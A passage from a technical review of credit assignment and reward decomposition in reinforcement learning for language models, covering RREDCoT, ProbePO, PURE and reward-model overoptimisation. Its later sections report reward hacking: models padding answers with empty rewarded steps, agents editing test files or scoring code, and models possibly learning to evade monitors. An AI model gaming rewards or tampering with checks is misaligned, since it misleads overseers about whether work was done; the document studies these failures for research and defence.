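PRIME (2025) applied implicit reward models to reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it keeps updating the reward model from outcome labels during training and combines the step rewards with the checked outcome. The outcome gives the policy a direct signal when the learned rewards are wrong, but it doesn't cancel their errors as the residual correction does. PRIME works only with right-or-wrong outcomes. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) removes this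 limit by learning from pairs of attempts at the same task, where one attempt did better than the other. It uses the agent's previous policy as the reference model.

### Splitting a checked answer

When a program can check answers, the change in the probability of success is a natural reward for each step. VinePPO estimates this change directly by having the current model finish the answer several times from every boundary between reasoning steps and counting the successes. These estimates are causal because the new endings depend only on the text up to the boundary, not on how the original answer continued. However, they take a lot of compute. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used 100 GPU-hours to produce such estimates for 30 competition problems, with up to 40 segments per answer.

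RREDCoT avoids the extra writing by using a reference solution. After each segment of the model's reasoning, the program computes two probabilities: that the model would now give the correct answer, and that it would write out the reference solution. A segment's raw credit is the sum of the changes in these probabilities. Using the reference solution doesn't violate causality, because it exists before the model writes its first word. But the estimate can be badly wrong if the model is following a valid method that differs from the reference.

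The next step is harder to justify. RREDCoT rescales the raw credits over the whole answer into weights, so an early segment's weight depends on later segments. It then multiplies GRPO's advantage in each segment by that segment's weight. Ielanskyi and colleagues appeal to the return equivalence theorem, which requires the weights to add up to 1. But that theorem is about rewards summed over an episode, and here each weight multiplies only its own segment's part of the gradient.

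A segment's share of the advantage can also have the wrong sign. Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, and its first segment raised the chance of success by 0.1 before the second lowered it by 0.3. Ielanskyi and colleagues report that in their main experiment they divided each change by the sum of the absolute changes, which here gives weights of 0.25 and −0.75. Multiplying these by −1 gives the good segment −0.25 and the mistake +0.75. Dividing by the signed total, −0.2, would give weights of −0.5 and 1.5, which become 0.5 and −1.5 after multiplication and so have the correct signs. It is unclear from the published formula how the program handles such cases.

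The main experiment trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters for 500 steps, with answers of up to 25,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH-500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

RREDCoT led on four of the five benchmarks, but by small margins. Its 5.8-point lead on AIME 2024 amounts to fewer than two of the exam's 30 problems. RREDCoT also needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as training without redistribution, and it used reference solutions, which GRPO did not. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from better credit assignment.

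In a separate analysis, Ielanskyi and colleagues measured each segment's importance by removing it and by computing gradients. These two measures agreed closely, whereas RREDCoT's credits were closest to the success rates of sampled endings. The researchers argue that removal and gradients identify what influenced an answer rather than what made it correct, and speculate that attention weights have the same limitation.

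Like VinePPO, ProbePO samples new endings, but only at a few boundaries where the model's prediction of the next words was uncertain. One experiment allowed 40 extra endings for each group of answers. At eight endings per boundary, that was enough to test five boundaries in the whole group. An answer with no tested boundary gets ordinary GRPO credit.

Since eight endings give a noisy estimate, ProbePO pulls each success rate towards the group's average. In the earlier group, two of eight answers were correct. Suppose one correct answer began with a detour from which all eight new endings failed. If the pull is equal to four extra samples at the group average, the estimate after the detour is (0 + 4 × 0.25)/12, or about 0.08. The estimated chance of success falls from 0.25 to 0.08 over the detour, then rises to 1 over the recovery. ProbePO divides both changes by σ, subtracts their average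 over all tokens and adds the result to GRPO's advantage. If both halves are equally long and the correction has full weight, the detour gets about +0.5 and the recovery about +3.0, whereas GRPO would give both +1.7.

The changes in success rate are causal, but the average that ProbePO subtracts depends on the whole answer. If all segments are equally long, this average is a fixed fraction of the GRPO advantage, so subtracting it only makes the update somewhat smaller. If segment lengths differ, the average is larger when the progress happened in long segments, so subtracting it slightly discourages such answers. This bias is milder than that of attention shares because each token also keeps its GRPO advantage, which is based on the full outcome.

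Hu and colleagues tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks. ProbePO beat GRPO in all 18 comparisons, by an average of 1.7 to 2.9 points. It also led by about 2 points with equal training time, so the extra endings justified the time they took. Choosing the boundaries at random lowered the average score by 1.3 points, and removing the pull towards the group average lowered it by 1.2.

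On the 7-billion-parameter model, ProbePO averaged 19.3%, compared with 17.6% for GRPO and 17.3% for VinePPO, which used more than ten times as many extra endings as ProbePO. More measurements didn't lead to better training here. Differences between neighbouring boundaries are often small, so VinePPO may have measured mainly noise at most of them.

### Agents that act over many turns

In agent training, a step usually means a whole turn, such as a tool call and the text around it. SPA-RL (stepwise progress attribution, 2025) trains a small neural network to estimate how much progress each turn made. Zhang counts it among the methods inspired by RUDDER. Its rewards are causal if the network receives only the turns so far. *T2SPO* (2026) estimates progress without training a new scoring model. It gives a frozen, pretrained prediction model examples from earlier successful attempts and updates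 those examples as training continues. It had higher overall success than the published GRPO results on the household simulation ALFWorld and the shopping simulation WebShop.

*AttnSR*, whose attention-based rewards depend on the final outcome, had mixed results on similar tasks. On ALFWorld, success rose from 91.2% with plain PPO to 97.1%, cutting failures from 24 to 8 in 274 tasks. A control that used the same total reward but gave more of it to later turns reached 92.3%, so the attention weights seem to matter. On WebShop, the success rate rose by 0.8 points while the average score fell by one point. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the score rose from 44.5% to 46.4%, and the agent needed 30% fewer steps.

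Only the ALFWorld improvement is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. That test accounts for random variation in the choice of tasks, but not between training runs.

The *AttnSR* paper acknowledges that its rewards may change the optimal policy. The extra budget is at most a quarter of the maximum outcome reward. If the running average of success is 0.9, a success earns between 1 and 1.025 in total, and a failure between −0.225 and 0. A success therefore always earns more than a failure, but the penalty for failing depends on how concentrated the attention was, which could reverse the ranking of two policies with similar success rates.

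*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) makes the most use of hindsight. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the record of an episode and identifies the earlier events that best explain the outcome. The program then moves the reward to those events without changing the total. If it moves the whole reward for a tool to the moment when the agent gathered the wood, the later decision to make the tool gets no reward-to-go, although the outcome depended on that decision.

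Corcoll and colleagues ran their experiments on games and recommendation systems, not language-model training. In Crafter, a game about gathering materials and making tools, PPO trained on a single final score learned almost nothing. Moving the reward worked at every episode length, and in episodes of 1,000 steps it scored about twice as much as LaRe, which builds rewards from a language model's code. As with attention shares, rewards that fail the causality condition can still help when there is otherwise hardly any signal.

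### What records of text can establish

It may be impossible to tell from an agent's records even whether an action helped or hurt, as the earlier example of the server in state 0 or 1 showed. Credit assigned from records is valid only if the records include both of the actions being compared and, among cases with the same recorded state, the choice of action is unrelated to any hidden cause of the outcome.

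An agent that learns from its own fresh attempts usually meets the first condition. It samples each action with probabilities that depend only on the text it sees, so its choices can't systematically match a hidden server state. The full-return policy gradient therefore stays valid. The condition is more likely to fail with records from a person or another system that knew something the text leaves out, or with records that omit part of what the agent saw.

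Zhang also audited how the literature deals with such problems. The survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026. Two researchers independently coded 42 of them in full and agreed on 88.5% of the labels. Of these 42 papers, 32 proposed a way of handling intermediate steps that are hard to check. Only 19 dealt with the difficulty of replaying an episode exactly, and only 10 with hidden information, although 23 were about agents or a mixture of settings. Zhang warns that the 42 are not a random sample, so the counts don't describe the whole field. The survey also contains at least one error. Zhang writes that RED trains an extra linear model to estimate each token's contribution, but RED's own paper uses the reward model as it is.

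Zhang ranks evidence for credit by how directly it tests an action's effect. The strongest evidence comes from the restored-state experiments described earlier, followed by records that meet the two conditions, and then by simulations of what another action would have done. Scores from reward models, process reward models and likelihood ratios are predictions that researchers still have to check against real continuations. By this standard, RED and the implicit process rewards supply predictions, while VinePPO and ProbePO measure what happens when the current model continues from a given point.

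Even those measurements are only approximate replays. Feeding the same text back into a model may not restore its internal state exactly, and small numerical differences can change what it writes next. Zhang recommends running nominally identical continuations several times to measure this noise.

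## Observed reward hacking and tests of the remedies

A reward model can rank finished answers well and still fail once another model is trained to maximise its scores. The clearest cases involve process reward models and reward models that score whole answers. Neither kind learns its rewards by splitting a return, so these cases are only indirect evidence about return decomposition.

There is less direct evidence of reward hacking. LSTM-based shaping could trap an agent in a loop on CliffWalking. Randomized decomposition scored very low on Walker2D when bags overlapped or left gaps, but the robot experiments reported only the hidden return, so a low score there may result from either reward hacking or a failure to learn.

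### Padding an answer with rewarded steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used PPO to train a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. The reward combined a check of the final answer with step scores from a process reward model. Each step could score up to 1, and the step scores were summed.

To label the steps for the process reward model, the team had another language model finish the solution eight times from each step. A step counted as correct if at least one of the eight completions reached the right answer. This rule often gives useless steps a good label, because a problem that was solvable before a useless step is usually still solvable after it.

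The trained model quickly found that weakness. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93, without calculating anything. Later steps consisted of an emoji or a single word, and a step reading "nothing" still scored 0.13. The whole answer had a return of 146, so it must have contained well over 100 steps. In the team's main settings, a correct final answer earns a reward of 5, so 40 steps scoring 0.13 each earn more than solving the problem.

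The table gives accuracy on the MATH benchmark when the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
| Checked answer only | 30.6% |
| Checked answer and a learned score for the whole answer | 30.6% |
| Checked answer and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Checked answer and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Checked answer and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
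| Checked answer and step scores with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is the result after the first of five passes through the training data, because the model got even worse later.

Clip and Delta are the team's two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold from every step score and then caps the result at zero. A good step earns nothing and a bad step costs something, so padding can't pay. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. If Pₖ is the process reward model's score for step k, the reward is

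r̂ₖ = Pₖ − Pₖ₊₁

except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets zero. The rewards for the whole answer then add up to P₁, however long the answer is.

This bounded total, which Gao, Xu and colleagues credit for Delta's success, can't fully explain it. Each Delta reward depends on the following step, so it breaks the causality condition, and reward-to-go no longer follows the gradient of the total. The rewards from step k onwards add up to Pₖ, so the update credits every step with its own score, whereas the gradient of the total would give process credit only to the first step. This unintended effect is probably what makes Delta useful, because each step is rewarded for its own quality and gains nothing from later steps.

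Simpler penalties did worse in a test on artificial answers. The team took correct solutions and added nonsense steps at the end, repeated a middle step, or repeated the last sentence. With a fixed penalty per step, solutions padded in the first two ways still received far more reward than the originals. With enough repetitions of the last sentence, both the fixed penalty and dividing by length gave the padded version a higher reward than the original.

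The remedies removed the damage, but accuracy with both in place was only 0.9 points higher than with the checked answer alone. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combination beat the checked answer alone on every measure but one.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, report that they gave up on process reward models while developing their large reasoning model, for three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes compute and complicates the system. They found process reward models good at choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. They give no numbers for these failed attempts and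 caution that the failures don't prove the approach can't work.

### Crediting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute reward hacking to adding up the step scores. When people use a process reward model to choose among finished answers, they usually judge each answer by its lowest step score, but reinforcement learning trains on the sum. The team's method, PURE, trains on the lowest score instead, which suits tasks like the earlier ten-step proof.

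Three invented answers show how the two rules differ:

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| One mistake, then four filler steps | 0.9, −0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| "Thank you." and nothing else | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The sum ranks the padded mistake above the correct solution. The minimum ranks those two correctly, but it ranks the empty pleasantry above both because an answer with very few steps has few chances to score badly.

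To fit the minimum into ordinary training code, PURE multiplies each step's score rᵢ by a weight:

wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The weights add up to 1, and at a small temperature T (PURE uses 0.1), nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. Steps up to and including the worst one then get roughly the minimum step reward as their reward-to-go, and later steps get roughly zero.

These weights depend on the whole answer, so PURE also breaks the causality condition. Suppose the first of two steps scores 0.9, and the second scores either 0.5 or 0.95. A second step that scores 0.95 gives the answer a higher minimum, but PURE credits it with only about 0.36, compared with about 0.49 for one that scores 0.5. The worse step therefore gets the higher reward-to-go. Rewarding the change in the lowest score so far would avoid this, giving −0.4 to the worse step and 0 to the better one. The reversal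 matters less for outright mistakes, since PURE's process reward model tends to score those below zero.

The experiments used about 8,000 mathematics problems and a process reward model trained on human labels of individual steps. Cheng and colleagues compared the sum and the minimum, each with and without checked answers for a tenth of the problems. Both versions with the sum collapsed at training step 25. By step 80 they averaged around 30 on the benchmarks, below the untrained model's 39.5. The versions with the minimum stayed stable for at least 200 steps. The next table gives the results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting model.

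| Training reward | Average of five tests | AMC23 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Checked answers for all problems | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Minimum step score | 49.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| Minimum step score and a tenth of the checked answers | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

The combination's lead comes almost entirely from AMC23, a test of only 40 problems. It also had the best average on two other starting models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points, so it probably does help, but by less than the headline figure. The gain in speed is clearer, since training with process rewards took about 30% as many steps as training on checked answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

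The minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. With process rewards alone, the process reward jumped at step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the same happened in every such run. The model had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for the pleasantry couldn't reflect that no solution would follow.

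Causal rewards need not have this problem. Ending the answer is also an action, and a causal model could score that decision using everything written so far. Cheng and colleagues instead added rewards from the checked answers, and an empty reply earns none of these.

They describe two other hacks. When the step rewards were summed, the model wrote opening thoughts about the problem but never solved it, because those thoughts scored well and attempted solutions often contained mistakes. In another version, the program subtracted the other answers' average step reward at every step. Answers with more steps therefore lost more, and the model ended up putting its whole solution into one very long step.

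### How far a proxy can be pushed

Gradual over-optimisation is easier to measure with a stand-in for human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and also measured its gold score.

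They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n means writing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The team fitted the best-of-n formula to results for n up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

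Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the two are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score then selects partly for noise, so the gold score rises on average only half as much as the proxy score, but it still rises. A decline requires errors that grow worse in the answers the optimised policy prefers, as the regret proofs suggest.

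Larger proxies and more data raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did hardly better than chance. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times didn't help. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

In a recent study with a much larger gold model, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

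σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the bound. If one answer in a thousand is relevant, 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 6.4, a little more than choosing the best of 1,000 answers.

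The peak gold score grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% when M increases 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted the data about as well as √(log M), so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments covered best-of-n and a reweighting of existing answers, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work.

The proof also assumes that the comparisons are chosen without knowledge of the rewards, so it does not apply to a method that gathers new scores where the current policy is exploiting the proxy. Return decomposition gathers such scores whenever it refits its model to new episodes.

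Guo and colleagues, who developed DeepSeek-R1, saw a similar divergence in actual training. While they trained against a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising as performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. They present this as reward hacking. It is weaker evidence than a gold-score curve, because the helpfulness reward wasn't meant to measure contest programming, and the model's answers could have become more helpful in other ways.

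### Features that only accompany success

Causal confusion occurs when a reward model gives reward for something that accompanies success without causing it. Suppose the walking robot leans forward in all its long walks, because fast robots tend to lean. A reward model could predict the distance of every walk well by assigning reward to leaning. An agent trained on that reward might then lean until it falls. Testing the model on more walks like the original ones wouldn't reveal the error, because lean and speed go together in all of them.

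The opening thoughts in the PURE experiments may be a real example. General remarks about a problem seldom contain a mistake, so a model trained to detect mistakes scores them highly. The high score does no harm in ordinary answers, where a solution follows the remarks, but reinforcement learning led the policy to write the remarks without a solution.

Researchers can test for causal confusion by changing the suspicious feature while keeping the true outcome the same. The padded solutions of Gao, Xu and colleagues do this, because repeating a step does not make a correct solution more correct. For the robot, an experimenter could change the lean in the recorded readings, keep the speed the same, and check whether the predicted reward changes. Scoring another episode in which the robot leans a lot but travels little would also expose the error, and refitting could then correct it.

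Training a new policy on an old reward model is another demanding test. A reward model that learned alongside one agent may be accurate only for the behavior that agent showed as it improved, and a new agent will make different mistakes as it learns. If the buffer keeps only recent episodes, the final reward model may also no longer fit the unskilled early behavior that every new agent goes through.

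ARES comes close to this test because it trains new agents on frozen rewards. Its mostly good results with the larger datasets are encouraging, but those datasets covered a whole learning process, including the early mistakes.

### Testing the remedies

Keeping the true return in the reward did not stop the model from collapsing in either experiment that summed step scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues checked every final answer, and Cheng and colleagues checked a tenth of them, but the result of the check was only one term in the sum, and other terms could outweigh it.

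The residual correction adds the true return to the learned rewards and subtracts the learned total. Suppose a wrong answer collects 6 learned points for filler. Adding only its outcome of 0 would leave a total of 6, but the correction also subtracts the 6 learned points, so the total is 0 and the filler earns nothing. Liu and colleagues tested this remedy directly on Walker2D, and learning was more robust with it. The drawback, as shown earlier, is that the learned rewards then act only as a baseline.

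Bounding the credit helped in both sets of language-model experiments, and it worked best together with the checked answer. Hacking started at step 270 with the minimum alone, but when a tenth of the answers were also checked, training was about as stable as with checked answers only. The checked answer can guide the policy when the learned part of the reward is too small to outweigh it.

Refitting on fresh trajectories has strong theoretical support, because new episodes contain the behaviour that the old model scored wrongly, but the experimental support is less direct. PRIME, which keeps updating its implicit step rewards from checked outcomes, averaged 48.9 on the five tests that Cheng and colleagues used, close to the 48.3 for checked answers alone and far above the score for summed process rewards. But PRIME also computes its rewards differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the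 effect of refitting. A cleaner experiment would train two agents from the same starting point, freeze the reward model for one of them, and plot the learned and true returns of both.

Ensemble methods train several reward models and rely less on their predictions where these differ, for example by giving the agent the lowest one as its reward. In the earlier example where the agent always took A and then B, models that split the return differently would predict different rewards for an episode that skips B. The agent would then have less reason to skip it. If all the models make the same error, their predictions agree and the ensemble doesn't help. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic adjustments reduced over-optimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues, summarises its finding that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".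 These studies concern language-model alignment, not return decomposition.

Penalties for moving away from the starting policy have a weaker record than their popularity suggests. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the penalty on KL divergence, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, and the proxy overstated the gold score by more at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. The padded answers and PURE's collapses also occurred with such a penalty, though PURE's was very small. In long runs, the penalty may not even keep the policy near its starting point, because the reference policy can change. Guo and colleagues periodically replaced it with the latest policy so that the model could keep exploring.

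Stopping early works if someone notices the divergence in time. Cheng and colleagues logged the checked answers even in runs that didn't train on them, which revealed the hacking at step 270. They report the best saved version of each model, so the 49.3 for process rewards alone already includes a form of early stopping. But they saved a version only every 50 steps, and the runs with summed rewards had collapsed by step 25. When Guo and colleagues had no reliable score, they limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps.

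This check requires a separate measurement of the true return. That is easy in return decomposition because every training episode already comes with its score. Plotting the average learned return next to the average true return takes almost no extra work, and a gap between them is a warning sign that the agent is exploiting the model. No gap appears if the model credits the wrong steps but gets the total right, as in the two-action example, where the agent never improves.

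### When the final score itself is wrong

Most of these remedies rely on the episode's score being correct. PURE's most sudden collapse happened when that score became unreliable. In a run with doubled process rewards on the general model Qwen2.5-7B, the program that checks final answers began to accept long, highly repetitive solutions at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. Cheng and colleagues tried giving zero reward to accepted solutions that a repetition detector had flagged, but this made little difference because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

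Agents that write and run code have more ways to get a false score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the task to get impossibly high scores. The models could tell that users didn't want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. Better credit assignment would have made the problem worse by crediting the score to the tampering.

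Several benchmarks now measure how often trained agents cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on chains of tool operations that offer shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the function that evaluates the work. It uses chain length as a proxy for the length of a real job, so it is relevant to agents that act over many turns.

The AI safety startup Gray Swan has launched a public tracker that includes a test for cheating. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, cheating rates over 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of cases. If every opportunity to cheat carried an independent 0.8% risk, an agent that met 100 of them would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

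Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, but still cheated 11% of the time. The next-best model cheated 39% of the time.

Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says models often learn to cheat in training, when passing a check earns the reward whether or not the work gets done. This is plausible, but the tracker tests finished models and doesn't show which training reward caused the cheating. A high cheating rate could come from a faulty final check, a learned step reward or something else in training, so it isn't evidence for or against return decomposition.

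The remedies differ in how much they help when the score is wrong:

| Remedy | Effect when the final score is wrong |
|---|---|
| Residual correction, or adding the true return | No help, because both pass the wrong score on to the agent |
| Refitting on fresh trajectories | No help if the new episodes get the same wrong scores; the model learns to reward the exploit |
| Ensemble trained on the same scores | Little help once exploits are common in the data, because every member learns to reward them |
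| Bounded or minimum credit | Limits what step rewards can add, but not what the false score itself pays |
| Penalty for leaving the starting policy | Can help, if the starting policy behaves well and the exploit requires a large change |
| Early stopping | Can help, if an independent measurement reveals the problem |
| A better score | Addresses the cause |

Improving the score requires detecting false successes. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) let agents solve programming problems in a setting where they could easily copy the expected outputs into their code or edit the test files. The researchers compared several detectors with human review. A language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases, but extra tests hidden from the agent improved detection very little.

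A detector that works on finished agents may fail once it is part of the training reward, because training then optimizes the policy against the detector too, as happened with PURE's repetition check. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that models trained under monitoring may learn that evading the monitor is the most efficient way to get their reward. Developers therefore need at least one check that is never part of the reward.
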